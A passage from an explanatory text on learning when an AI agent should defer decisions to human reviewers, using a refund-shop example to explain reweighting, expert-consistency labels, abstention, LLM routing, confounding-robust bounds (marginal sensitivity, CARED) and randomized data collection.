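| Scene images, simulated humans | 0.3 | 341 | 376 | 379 | 423 |
| TMC texts, simulated humans | 0.3 | 4,920 | 5,544 | 5,643 | 5,736 |
| MLC images, crowd workers | 0.3 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Focus, sentences from biomedical papers, crowd workers | 0.05 | 235 | 231 | 231 | 238 |

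The figures are total rewards on the test set after subtracting costs. Joint training had the highest total on all four datasets, but its lead was clear only on the Scene images. On the TMC texts and the Focus sentences, the lead was about as large as the uncertainty in the results.

Two-stage training also failed on the Focus data. When human decisions were free, humans alone earned 250 and joint training matched them, but two-stage training earned only 231.5, almost exactly what the agent earned alone. Its router must have left nearly every decision to the agent.

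A likely reason is that the router learned from the same rows as the agent. If the agent has learned to repeat the reviewer's action wherever that action succeeded, its term in the objective on those rows is 1 / ĥ, which is at least 1, while the human's term is at most 1. The agent then looks at least as good as the human on every training row, however badly it does on new requests. A shop can reduce this risk by training the router on rows the agent has not learned from. Gao and colleagues also capped the weights at 10 in their 2021 experiments.

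The advantage of a team shrank as the agent improved, as expected from the example. On the MLC images, joint training beat the agent alone by 12.7 points when the agent's network had two hidden units, and by 8.7 points when it had eight. These networks are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how much a modern language-model agent would gain from specializing. Specializing should still help such an agent only if getting better at some cases makes it worse at others.

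### Choosing which human gets the case

The router can also pick a particular reviewer. The log shows how only one reviewer handled each request, so Gao and colleagues estimate the probability that each reviewer received a given kind of case, then weight the human outcomes by that probability too.

The five Focus workers were right 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the time. When there was no penalty for using a human, the router that could choose between them scored 270, compared with 250 when the worker was picked at random, and it never used the weakest one. But the test set held about 300 sentences, so sending every one to the best worker would have scored about 279, more than the router did. In a real shop, a single reviewer can't take every request. Gao and colleagues suggest raising the penalty for using reviewers who would otherwise get too many cases.

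### Logs from an agent that already defers

When humans decided every case in a log, the value of always deferring is the average outcome minus the cost of deferring, so only the value of the agent's decisions has to be estimated. If an agent handled some of the cases, the outcomes of human decisions on those cases are missing too. Gao and colleagues leave such logs to future work and expect them to need more careful reweighting.

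If the shop keeps its agent and retrains only the router, the previous section already contains what it needs. With p(x) for the probability that the old rule deferred, the objective becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ r(xᵢ) · ( Dᵢ / p(xᵢ) ) · (Yᵢ − c) + (1 − r(xᵢ)) · ( (1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − p(xᵢ)) ) · Yᵢ ]

Both terms now carry a weight, and each row contributes to only one of them.

Retraining the agent's actions is harder, but the log helps somewhat because reviewers sometimes choose actions that the old agent would not. Suppose that on one kind of request the old agent always gave a refund, the old rule deferred 20% of cases at random, and reviewers gave store credit in 60% of those. Credit then appears in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the rows for that kind of request. The shop can estimate how an agent that always gives credit would do by weighting the credit rows by 1 / 0.12, or about 8.3.

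This depends on the "single-blind" assumption and on reviewers having had no unlogged reasons for giving credit.

### Actions that humans never choose

No weight can help when humans always make the same choice. Gao and colleagues give the example of an airline employee who never offers twice the fare to a passenger with a minor delay. Nobody knows how that offer would turn out, but the employee's consistency may be informative.

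In a 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the human's judgment as a substitute label. They first train a model to predict the human's decision, then make this substitution only where the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome. At the child-welfare hotline, a call that workers would almost certainly screen out gets the label "no placement", as if somebody had investigated it and found nothing. All other calls keep their recorded outcomes.

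On the hotline's real records, these labels barely changed overall accuracy, because the model could predict few screen-outs with such confidence. In the partly simulated version, the labels corrected the model's failure to generalize to screened-out calls.

However, a model can confidently predict a decision on which experts would disagree. If one reviewer handles nearly all the requests from overseas and refuses every one, a model will predict refusal with near certainty, though colleagues might have approved half of them. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, check for this by calculating how each prediction would shift if one expert's decisions counted slightly more in training. They treat a case as consistent only if the influence is spread over many experts and shifts the prediction in the same direction,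 or if no expert has a noticeable influence.

They also describe a version that defers the consistent cases to humans and trains the model only on the rest. This reverses the usual order, because the human's answer is easiest to predict on the consistent cases. The version suits decisions in which the recorded outcome misses part of what the experts care about. For example, a dispute within sixty days doesn't measure whether the shop treated the customer fairly.

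Gao and colleagues use the same idea for actions. When humans always choose one of two actions for a type of case, the method fills in a poor outcome for the other action and then trains as before. This changes little when outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, because plain reweighting already counts missing outcomes as 0, but it matters when bad outcomes have negative values.

They found some support in two datasets of real human answers for trusting consistency. On tweets that crowd workers had checked for hate speech, the average reward was 0.48 out of a possible 0.50 where the workers' choice was almost certain, but 0.04 where it was close to random. The pattern was the same on everyday photographs. On the tweets, filling in poor outcomes raised the jointly trained system's total reward from 85 to 146 when it trained on half of the data, and from 76 to 103 when it trained on 70%.

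### When the experts agree and are wrong

Gao and colleagues prove that, if the propensities are right, filling in poor outcomes makes the estimated value of a new policy too low by at most the amount that the humans lose through their consistent mistakes. For example, suppose reviewers always refuse a certain kind of refund request that makes up 3% of the total, and granting these requests would always end well while refusing them always ends badly. The estimate for a policy that grants them all is then 3 percentage points too low.

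The estimate can only be too low, because the method assumes the worst outcome for every untried action, as the worst-case bounds did. If the new policy still looks better than the current one, the filled-in outcomes are not the reason. But a learner that maximizes this estimate will never grant those refunds. It copies the reviewers' mistake, and the shop misses an improvement equal to the theorem's small error.

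Simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues show how widely experts must share a mistake before it does harm. They took patient data from an emergency department and simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a patient who needed priority above one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on expert decisions only | Experts' decisions where consistent, outcomes elsewhere |
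|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable on some patients, random on others | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of the experts turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method withstood severe bias as long as some decisions went against that bias, because it then didn't count the biased cases as consistent. When all the experts turned away every woman, the method replaced recorded outcomes with less informative substitute labels.

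De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects people from different groups with and without the substitute labels. The gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points in the last scenario, but it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios, where the method did no harm. A large shift therefore warrants a closer look but doesn't prove bias. They say that the data can't separate shared knowledge from shared error.

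Consistent decisions are evidence only if several people were free to decide otherwise. In an agent's log, the consistency may come from a rule instead of anyone's judgment. If the shop's software sends every request over an arbitrary limit of $500 to a reviewer, a model can predict these deferrals perfectly, but this doesn't show that the agent would handle the requests badly.

### Policy learning with abstention

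The methods so far give every case to whichever side has the higher estimate, even if the estimates are nearly equal and based on a few rows. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds the option to abstain, which means leaving the case to a human or to some safe default. Suppose the agent can offer a refund or store credit, and the log contains both, assigned at random. The learner looks for a rule that chooses one of the two for each request or abstains.

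It finds the requests to leave alone by comparing rules:

1. Split the log into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the rule with the highest reweighted value among those that never abstain.
3. Collect all the rules whose estimated values are so close to the best that the data can't reliably separate them.
4. Turn each of these into a rule that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
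5. On the second half, choose the abstaining rule with the highest value.

For example, the best rule might refund orders under $50 and give credit above that, and a rule that refunds orders up to $80 might do almost as well. The two rules disagree only on orders between $50 and $80, so the combined rule abstains there. The learner never has to estimate how much better one action is than the other for each request.

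The last step needs a value for abstaining, which Sawarni and colleagues define as

( Y(refund) + Y(credit) ) / 2 + p.

The value of abstaining is the average result of a coin toss between the two actions, plus a bonus p. If refunds end well 80% of the time and credit 76%, a coin toss gives 78%. With a bonus of 3 percentage points, abstaining counts as 81%, which is better than either action. If the rates are 90% and 70%, abstaining counts as 83%, so the learner should give the refund. In general, abstaining has the highest value when the two actions' success rates differ by less than 2p.

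The guarantee concerns regret, here the value of the best rule that never abstains minus the value of the learned rule, including its bonuses. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

( d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ) / ( p · n · κ² ).

Here n is the number of logged cases, d measures how flexible the permitted rules are (their VC dimension), and κ is the smallest propensity of either action. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data cuts this limit to a quarter. Without a bonus, the limit shrinks as 1/√n, so four times the data only halves it. The improvement comes from letting the learner abstain on close calls, because telling two nearly equal actions apart takes a lot of data.

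The fast guarantee therefore depends heavily on the bonus p, and becomes worthless as p approaches zero. Halving κ makes the limit four times as large. More importantly, the formula assumes that handing over is worth p more than a coin toss and includes no measurement of the human. When two actions are equally good, as with the seller who has gone out of business, a reviewer may have nothing to add, yet the learner would abstain and the shop would pay for the review. A shop with logged human outcomes should use those instead of the assumed bonus, but the fast guarantee would then need a new proof.

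In a second use, which fits deferral more directly, the shop can treat "act" and "defer" as the two actions and let abstaining mean that the current deferral rule stays in force for that request. Sawarni and colleagues' procedure fills every abstention with the existing rule's choice, tests the resulting rule on fresh data, and adopts it only if a lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. It tries several bonuses in turn and tightens the test to allow for the number of attempts.

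In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this procedure kept the rate of false improvements at or below its 5% target. With at least 1,000 cases, it found real improvements more often than the competing methods, but with 500 or fewer it did worse than testing the single best rule. The data were synthetic, with known propensities, and the method handles only two actions. Sawarni and colleagues also leave open how to run it efficiently for common kinds of rule, such as decision trees.

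### Routing to a stronger language model

An agent can also defer to another model. A company may send easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one, and its log records only how the chosen model did. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) learn a router from such logs. They score each answer by its accuracy minus λ times its cost, so a larger λ gives more weight to saving money.

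Their method first uses the doubly robust formula to estimate the score that every model would have earned on every question. It then trains a network whose outputs are the probabilities of choosing each model, and maximizes

Σₜ Ŷ(t) · P(choose t | x),

averaged over the questions, where Ŷ(t) is the estimated score of model t. Training on the choice itself means that a prediction error matters only if it leads to the wrong model. If one model would score 90 and another 40, the router loses nothing by believing 75 and 50.

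They tested it on two public collections, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13. Both contain every model's answer to every question, so they could hide all but one answer to each question and later check the router's choices. The scores on SPROUT were as follows.

| Training method | Score when cost doesn't matter (λ = 0) | Score at λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Common method that ignores how the log arose | 66.9 | 54.1 |
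| Separate outcome model for each language model | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| Doubly robust scores, then choose the highest prediction | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubly robust scores, trained on the choice itself | 85.0 | 65.5 |
| All answers visible in training | 86.0 | 67.0 |

A router trained on one answer per question came within 1 to 1.5 points of one trained on all 13 answers. Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate outcome model for each language model. Training the router on the choice of model added another 1.5 to 2 points, and the doubly robust correction contributed little. However, on RouterBench at λ = 1,000, the separate outcome models did better, scoring 50.2 compared with 47.6 for the network trained on the choice.

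The simulated log was easier to learn from than a real one because Tsiourvas and colleagues picked the logged model at random, with each of the 13 models having at least a 3% chance on every question. If a company always sends long questions to its strongest model, its log contains no outcomes from the other models on those questions. However, the company can rerun a sample of old questions through its other models, which costs money but has no side effects.

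The log also broke one of the method's assumptions. The router saw only the question, but the chance of picking a model for the log rose with its actual accuracy on that question. A model that would answer correctly was about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that would fail, so a model that is right half the time would appear to be right about 73% of the time in the log. This may have done little harm here, because it raised every model's apparent accuracy without changing their order. It would do more harm if it inflated only one option's record, as could happen when reviewers check unlogged fraud records before approving a proposal.

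## When the human knows something the log does not record

Reviewers often know things that the log doesn't record. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give the example of customer service staff who base compensation partly on a customer's emotions on the phone, which an old computer system can't store. When such information is missing, estimates of the agent's success based on cases that humans decided are misleading. The humans' access to this information is also a good reason to hand cases to them.

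### An unlogged phone call

Suppose the agent proposes a refund on 1,000 requests about missing parcels that all look the same in the log. It defers every one to a reviewer, who phones the customer before approving or refusing the refund but doesn't log the call.

| Customer's account on the phone | Requests | Approved | A refund would end well | A refusal would end well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 500 | 400 | 90% | 30% |
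| Unconvincing | 500 | 100 | 40% | 80% |

The log contains only the totals. Of the 500 approved refunds, 400 ended well (80%), and of the 500 refusals, 350 did (70%), so the reviewers' overall success rate was 75%. Someone who treats the approved refunds as typical will conclude that the agent alone would have succeeded 80% of the time, 5 points more than the reviewers, but it would have succeeded only 65% of the time, 10 points less. The calls let reviewers approve mostly the refunds that would end well, which makes refunds in general look safer than they are and also explains why the reviewers do better than the agent.

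Hidden information doesn't always help reviewers. Suppose the convincing customers were also the angriest, and reviewers approved only 100 of their requests but 400 of the others. The reviewers would then have succeeded 45% of the time. Refunds would appear to succeed 50% of the time, although the true figure is still 65%. The log shows how well the reviewers did overall, but not how well the agent would have done on the same requests.

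If the agent had executed some of these requests at random, reweighting would have given its success rate without anyone knowing about the calls.

Gao and Yin prove that a router should hand a case to the human whenever the human, using the hidden information, is expected to do better after costs than the agent can without it. In the earlier experiments on joint training, humans were useful partly because the agent's model was too simple, so their advantage shrank as the model improved. A better model doesn't help with the missing parcels because the agent has no access to the call, but giving it a transcript might.

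### The marginal sensitivity model

If we assume nothing about the reviewers, the agent's success rate on these requests could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden information may have influenced the recorded choices.

Let e(x) be the recorded propensity, here the share of requests with features x that reviewers approved. Let e(x, u) be the true propensity, which also depends on the hidden information u. The model compares the odds of approval, meaning the probability of approving divided by the probability of refusing, with and without u:

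1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] / [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

The parameter Λ (lambda) is at least 1. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounder. If Λ = 2, the hidden information can at most double or halve the odds.

For example, a recorded propensity of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. With Λ = 2, the true odds lie between 2 and 8, so the true propensity is between 0.667 and 0.889. The weight in a reweighted estimate is therefore no longer fixed at 1.25 and can be anything from 1.125 to 1.5. In general, if the recorded weight is W, the true weight lies between

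1 + (W − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(W − 1).

The range is much wider for rare choices. A recorded propensity of 0.2 gives a weight of 5, and with Λ = 2 the true weight could be anywhere from 3 to 9.

In the phone example, reviewers approved half of all requests (odds of 1), 80% of those with convincing callers (odds of 4) and 20% of the others (odds of 1/4). The true Λ is therefore 4.

### Bounds on each action's outcome

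The lowest success rate that refunds could have had comes from giving the failures the highest possible weight and the successes the lowest. With Λ = 4, each approved request has a weight between 1.25 and 5. The 400 successes then count as 400 × 1.25 = 500 requests and the 100 failures as 100 × 5 = 500, so the lower bound is 500 / 1,000 = 50%.

For the upper bound, the failures get the lowest weight and stand for 125 requests. Giving every success a weight of 5 would make the successes stand for 2,000 requests, but there are only 1,000 in total, so the successes can stand for at most 875 and the upper bound is 87.5%. Bounds that respect this total are called sharp, because they are the tightest the data and the assumed Λ allow. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general formula for them. For the lower bound, the worst 1/(1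 + Λ) of the outcomes get the highest weight and the rest get the lowest.

| Assumed Λ | Success rate if every request got a refund | Success rate if every request got a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% to 85% | 55% to 77.5% |
| 4 | 50% to 87.5% | 44% to 81% |
| No limit | 40% to 90% | 35% to 85% |
| Truth | 65% | 55% |

If the shop assumes Λ = 2, which is too low, its range for refunds does not include the true value. With the correct Λ, the range includes the true value but is only about a quarter narrower than with no assumption.

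### How CARED decides when to defer

In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit turn such bounds into a deferral rule, using a log in which a human decided every case. Y⁺(x, a) and Y⁻(x, a) are the upper and lower bounds on the average outcome of action a. A simple policy takes an action if its lower bound is above the other action's upper bound, and defers if the two ranges overlap. It would refund the missing parcels with Λ = 1 but defer with Λ = 2, because the ranges then overlap between 70% and 77.5%.

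This policy's weakness is that it doesn't account for how well the reviewers do or what they cost. Suppose Λ = 1.75. Refunds then succeed at least 72.5% of the time and refusals at most 76%, so the policy defers. But if a review costs the equivalent of 5 points, the reviewers' 75% success rate is worth only 70%. The agent should give refunds instead, because even their worst-case rate of 72.5% is higher.

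Ghoummaid and Shalit's own method, CARED (Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral), gives each option a cost and learns to choose the cheapest. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the cost of taking action a is

C(x, a) = Y⁺(x, 1 − a) − Y⁻(x, a),

the most that the other action could have gained on average. The cost of deferring uses the logged decision aᵢ and its outcome yᵢ. There are two versions:

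- conservative: Y⁻(x, 1 − aᵢ) − yᵢ
- optimistic: Y⁺(x, 1 − aᵢ) − yᵢ

Both versions compare the human's result with what the other action might have achieved. The conservative version uses the low estimate, which makes deferring look better. The optimistic version uses the high estimate and so leads to fewer deferrals. The average costs for the missing parcels with Λ = 2 are as follows.

| Option | Calculation | Cost |
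|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.775 − 0.70 | 0.075 |
| Refuse | 0.85 − 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Defer, conservative | Average of (0.55 − 0.80) and (0.70 − 0.70) | −0.125 |
| Defer, optimistic | Average of (0.775 − 0.80) and (0.85 − 0.70) | 0.0625 |

Deferring has the lowest loss in both versions. If the shop adds 0.05 to that loss for the review, the agent still defers in the conservative version, but in the optimistic version the loss from deferring rises to 0.1125 and the agent gives the refund. The conservative version favors the reviewer because it assigns the agent the largest loss the bounds allow and the reviewer the smallest.

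To train the rule, CARED adapts Mozannar and Sontag's loss. A model gives each of the three options a probability pⱼ, and the loss for one logged case is

−Σⱼ wⱼ · log pⱼ, with wⱼ = maxₖ c(k) − c(j),

where c(j) is the cost of option j. The most expensive option gets a weight of zero and the cheapest gets the largest weight. With the conservative cost, an approved refund that ended well has weights of 0.75 for deferring, 0.225 for refunding and 0 for refusing. A refusal that ended badly has weights of 0, 0.625 and 0.40. The reviewers' successes therefore push the model toward deferring, and their failures push it away. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained rule picks the option with the lowest average cost.

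Ghoummaid and Shalit also prove that the option with the lowest loss for a case is at least as good as both the human's choice and the simple policy's. The proof requires both of the individual case's potential outcomes to lie within the bounds. This is a demanding condition because the bounds are for averages. It can't hold for the missing parcels, where every outcome is 0 or 1 and the bounds run from 0.70 to 0.85. In the theorem, the choice can also depend on the case's own logged outcome, which isn't available when a new case arrives.

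### Tests of CARED

Ghoummaid and Shalit first repeated a simulation by Gao and Yin, with 2,000 cases for training and 10,000 for testing. The true Λ was about 12, and they tested assumed values from about 1 to 55. CARED did better than the simulated human at every assumed value. Gao and Yin's method did so only when the assumed value was fairly close to the true one.

The second test used records from a trial of child care and home visits for premature babies, with simulated outcomes and one feature hidden from the learner. Ghoummaid and Shalit created an expert who always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. In the other cases, the expert made the choice recorded in the original data. Averaged over 1,000 versions of the dataset, CARED again beat the expert at every assumed Λ. It did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, close to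 the share in which the expert was always right. This suggests it had learned where the expert was reliable, which the simple policy can't do. At very high values of Λ, the bounds became uninformative and CARED's results approached the expert's.

### Worst-case weights and overlapping ranges

Gao and Yin start with an agent policy and a router, then find the weights within the permitted ranges that make the agent's results look worst. They adjust the policy and the router to do better under those weights, and repeat both steps. The human's results need no weights, so the uncertainty lowers only the agent's estimated results.

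Gao and Yin's method requires the true weights to lie within the assumed ranges. If they do, and the trained system beats the reviewers even under the worst weights, then with enough data it will beat them in reality. The bounds aren't sharp, because the method divides by the sum of the weights without requiring that sum to match the number of requests. For refunds with Λ = 2, this gives a range of 67% to 89% instead of 70% to 85%. Gao and Yin leave tighter bounds to future work.

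Li and colleagues use sharp bounds but object to CARED's deferral cost because it contains the raw outcome of a single case, which makes the training signal depend partly on luck. In their example, one action's average outcome lies between 5 and 15 and the other's between 8 and 18, and an expert chose the second action. If the result was 17, the conservative deferral cost is 5 − 17 = −12, but if it was 9, the cost is 5 − 9 = −4.

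They instead train the model to match a target calculated from the ranges alone. The target probability of deferring is the length of the overlap divided by the total length the ranges cover, here 7 / 13 = 0.54. The two actions get separate probabilities that add up to 1, here 0.39 and 0.61, based on the distance between the midpoints of the ranges relative to that total length. The system picks the option with the largest of the three probabilities, here the second action.

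This target is steadier, but it doesn't compare the human's results with the agent's. The luck that Li and colleagues object to averages out over many similar cases, and CARED uses the outcomes to learn whether the human performs well. The difference matters for the missing parcels, where deferring is correct if reviews are free.

| Method | Decision with Λ = 2 | Decision with Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
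| Simple policy | Defer, because the ranges overlap | Defer, because the ranges overlap |
| CARED, optimistic | Defer (cost 0.06, refund 0.08) | Defer (cost 0.09, refund 0.31) |
| Gao and Yin, compared with the reviewers' 75% | Defer (agent's worst case 67%) | Defer (agent's worst case 50%) |
| Li and colleagues | Refund (0.68, defer 0.25) | Defer (0.71, refund 0.57) |

In their own tests, Li and colleagues' method did better than nearly all the others. On the data about premature babies, it had the highest average outcome for most assumed values of Λ while deferring less than a third as often as CARED. That would greatly reduce the workload in an organization with few reviewers.

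Ghoummaid and Shalit found that a wrong Λ hardly affected CARED, but when Li and colleagues repeated the same simulation, CARED performed much worse if the assumed Λ was far from the true value. Both groups were testing a method of their own against older ones, and small differences in tuning may explain the conflicting results. The ranking of the three methods is therefore uncertain.

The simulation also favors deferral, because the hidden information is which action would work better in each case, and the simulated human leans toward that action. Real reviewers may pick up both useful facts and irrelevant impressions.

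Gao and Yin's other tests are somewhat more realistic. They used 10,459 applications for home equity credit and simulated three loan officers, two who rarely used unrecorded information (Λ of about 1.1) and one who used it more (about 2.7). A version of the method with a separate Λ for each officer did best when those values were correct. When they assumed 2.7 for all three, the gains shrank but didn't disappear. They got similar results on data from a stroke trial, where methods that ignored hidden confounding didn't reliably improve on the baseline. Their method also did best on the Focus data over a wide range of assumed values of Λ, but Gao and Yin created that confounding themselves by deleting the highest fifth of outcomes for one action and the lowest fifth for the other.

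### Limits on the missing outcomes

Few people can say how much a phone call changes a reviewer's odds of approving. It may be easier to estimate how much worse the refused refunds would have turned out than the approved ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, base their bounds on this difference. With Y = 1 for a bad outcome, they define

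δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | refused, x) − P(Y = 1 | approved, x)

and ask the analyst for an upper and a lower limit on it. The overall failure rate is then the rate among approved cases plus δ(x) times the share of cases refused.

In the phone example, 20% of approved refunds failed. Suppose experienced reviewers believe that the refused ones would have failed at least as often, but at most two and a half times as often. Then 20% to 50% of the refused refunds would have failed, so δ lies between 0 and 0.30. If the agent had refunded everyone, 20% to 35% of the requests would have failed, which gives a success rate of 65% to 80%. The marginal sensitivity model with the correct Λ gives a much wider range, 50% to 87.5%, because it allows the refused refunds to fail less often than the approved ones or up to four times as often.

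Rambachan and colleagues developed the bounds mainly to evaluate predictive models, such as credit scores. The same limits on δ give a range for a model's average error or for the share of bad cases it catches. Rambachan and colleagues also show that the marginal sensitivity model implies particular limits on δ, so an analyst can translate from one to the other.

The limits can also come from data. If reviewers get cases at random, the differences in their approval rates restrict δ, by the same logic as the bounds from several reviewers. A proxy, which is a related outcome observed for everyone, can also restrict it. A lender might use defaults on an applicant's other loans. The refund shop might learn from its payment provider which customers disputed purchases elsewhere. If the proxy matches the true outcome 90% of the time and is bad for 30% of refused customers, then between 20% and 40%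 of their refunds would have failed. This range assumes that the proxy is as accurate for refused customers as for approved ones, which the shop can't check.

A shop that can't agree on limits can calculate how large δ would have to be to change its decision. Judging by the log, the agent alone appears to succeed 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the reviewers after subtracting the cost of review. That advantage disappears if the refused refunds would have failed more than twice as often as the approved ones, so the shop only has to judge whether the true factor is above or below 2. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold the breakdown level. They calculated one for personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden confounding, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The breakdown level was the amount of hidden confounding at which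 that difference would vanish.

### Exact estimates from a shadow variable

Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, get an exact answer instead of a range while allowing for hidden confounders. They study selective labels and let a lender's chance of approving a loan depend on how the loan would turn out. To do this, they assume that the log contains a shadow variable, which is a feature related to the outcome but unrelated to the decision once the outcome and the other recorded features are fixed.

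Suppose reviewers can't see whether a customer ordered through the shop's app or its website, and refunds to app customers end well more often.

| Order made through | Requests | Approved and ended well | Approved and ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 500 | 320 | 40 |
| Website | 500 | 200 | 100 |

Let each approved success stand for w₁ requests and each approved failure for w₀. If the weights are the same for both groups, then

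320 · w₁ + 40 · w₀ = 500 and 200 · w₁ + 100 · w₀ = 500.

The solution is w₁ = 1.25 and w₀ = 2.5, so reviewers approved 80% of the refunds that would end well and 40% of those that would end badly. If the shop had refunded everyone, (320 + 200) × 1.25 / 1,000 = 65% of refunds would have ended well, compared with 79% of the refunds that reviewers approved.

The method also needs the shadow variable to carry enough information about the outcome, a condition called completeness. If refunds to app and website customers had the same success rate, the two equations would be multiples of each other and couldn't determine both weights. The variable may also turn out to affect the decision. If app customers can upload better photos, reviewers may approve more of their honest claims, and the weights will differ between the groups.

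Chu and colleagues used simulations with hidden confounding to compare their estimator with a doubly robust one that does not account for the confounding. For one decision rule and 2,000 cases, their estimator had a bias of 0.01 and a typical total error of 0.22, compared with 0.31 and 0.35 for the doubly robust one. But with 1,000 cases, their estimator had the larger total error for the same rule, 0.80 compared with 0.44, because its estimates varied so much between samples. A shop with a small log may therefore do better with the doubly robust estimator, despite its bias.

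They also tested the method on loan data from 42,777 customers, with the applicant's number of social connections as the shadow variable. A statistical test showed no significant evidence against that choice, but this doesn't prove it valid. The resulting lending rule scored much higher than its competitors. But Chu and colleagues calculated the scores with their own estimator, so the scores are also wrong if the shadow variable was unsuitable.

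The method counts a refusal as worth zero, so, like contraction, it fits best where refusing an action rules out the harm.

### Choosing Λ

Λ can't be determined from the log, even with more data, because reviewers who approved half of the missing-parcel requests by tossing a coin could have produced the same totals as reviewers who made phone calls. If the reviewers had tossed a coin, the true success rate of refunds would be 80%, and Λ would be 1.

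Gao and Yin suggest using recorded features as a reference point. The shop removes one feature, such as the order value, from its model of the reviewers' decisions and measures how much the predicted odds change. If the odds change by a factor of up to 1.8, then Λ = 1.8 would cover hidden information that matters no more than the order value. But a reviewer who phones a customer because the record is unclear may rely on the call more than on anything in the log. The shop would do better to have reviewers write down what they learned from a few hundred calls, then measure how much those notes change the odds.

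Ghoummaid and Shalit propose adjusting Λ until the system defers as many cases as the reviewers can handle. This is practical, but Λ then reflects staffing rather than how much the reviewers know, so the bounds lose their original meaning.

The model also fails if hidden information fully determines any decision. Suppose one customer in fifty admits on the phone that the parcel arrived, and the reviewer always refuses those refunds. The true odds of approval for those customers are zero, which no finite Λ allows. Limits on δ are less vulnerable to this problem because they restrict only the average outcome of the refused cases.

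### When reviewers change

All three deferral methods assume that future reviewers will have the same information as those in the log and use it in the same way. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method can't directly handle a different expert, and that introducing the system may change how experts behave.

The result in the phone example depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the shop adopts a rule that defers all missing-parcel requests, and the reviewers become too busy to make calls. If they still approve half of the requests but can't tell the customers apart, their success rate falls from 75% to 60%. The agent alone would succeed 65% of the time, so deferring would lose 5 points instead of gaining 10, before counting the cost of the reviews.

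The shop keeps observing the outcomes of deferred requests, so the new success rate will at least appear in the log. The shop should compare these outcomes with the old results for the same kind of request, and record whether the reviewer made a call.

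## Collecting the missing outcomes by random assignment

An unlogged phone call distorts the shop's estimates only because it influenced which proposals went ahead. If a random number generator makes that choice instead, the call can't influence it, and the shop doesn't have to assume anything about how much the reviewers know.

Each log entry lacks the outcome of the choice not made, so the shop needs two random samples. It executes some proposals that it would otherwise have withheld, and it sends reviewers some requests that the agent would otherwise have executed alone.

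### Executing some refused proposals

Suppose the shop picks 40 of the 800 refused proposals at random and executes them anyway, and 10 succeed. At that rate, 200 of the 800 would have succeeded. Adding the 1,080 successes among the approved proposals gives 1,280 out of 2,000, so the agent alone would have succeeded on an estimated 64% of the deferred requests. The humans succeeded on 90%. Deferring therefore raised the success rate by an estimated 26 points, before the cost of review, with a 95% interval of about 5.4 points either way. From the log alone, the gain could have been anywhere from −4 to +36 points.

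Of the 40 executed proposals, 30 failed. Reviewers' own solutions failed 10% of the time, so they would have failed on about 4 of these requests. Collecting the data for the estimate therefore caused about 26 extra failures for the shop.

The shop could also skip the review and execute a random 100 of the 2,000 deferred requests. A reviewer would have refused about 40 of them, so the expected harm is the same, but the interval widens to about 9 points either way. The shop learns little from the other 60, because it already observes the outcomes of approved requests. But it saves 100 reviews, and its estimate includes any effect of the wait for a reviewer. It also avoids overruling its staff, who may review less carefully once they know that a refusal doesn't always count.

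### Reviewing some requests that the agent would have executed

The bounds showed that deferring all 8,000 executed requests could at best break even, but some kinds of request may still be worth reviewing. Suppose 1,000 of them concern damaged goods, and the agent succeeds on only 80% of these. The shop sends a random 200 to reviewers instead of letting the agent execute them, and 180 end well (90%), compared with 640 of the 800 that the agent executes (80%). The gain is 10 percentage points, give or take 5, so the low end of the interval is right at the 5-point gain where a review breaks even.

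This sample mainly takes reviewer time. The time spent on the 200 reviews was worth as much as 10 good outcomes, and here the reviews produced about 20 additional good outcomes. The two samples carry different risks because this one gives a decision to a reviewer the shop already trusts, while the other carries out an action the reviewer has just judged to be wrong.

Reviewing requests after the agent has executed them is easier to arrange, but the shop learns less from it. Suppose a reviewer looks at 200 executed requests about damaged goods and would have stopped 40 of the actions, of which 24 ended badly and 16 well. The shop still doesn't know how the reviewer's alternatives would have turned out. If they had all succeeded, deferring would have gained 24 / 200 = 12 percentage points, and if they had all failed, it would have lost 16 / 200 = 8. This range is much narrower than the −80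 to +20 that the outcomes alone allow, and the review harms no customer. The range is valid only if the reviewer doesn't know the outcomes and takes no more care than usual.

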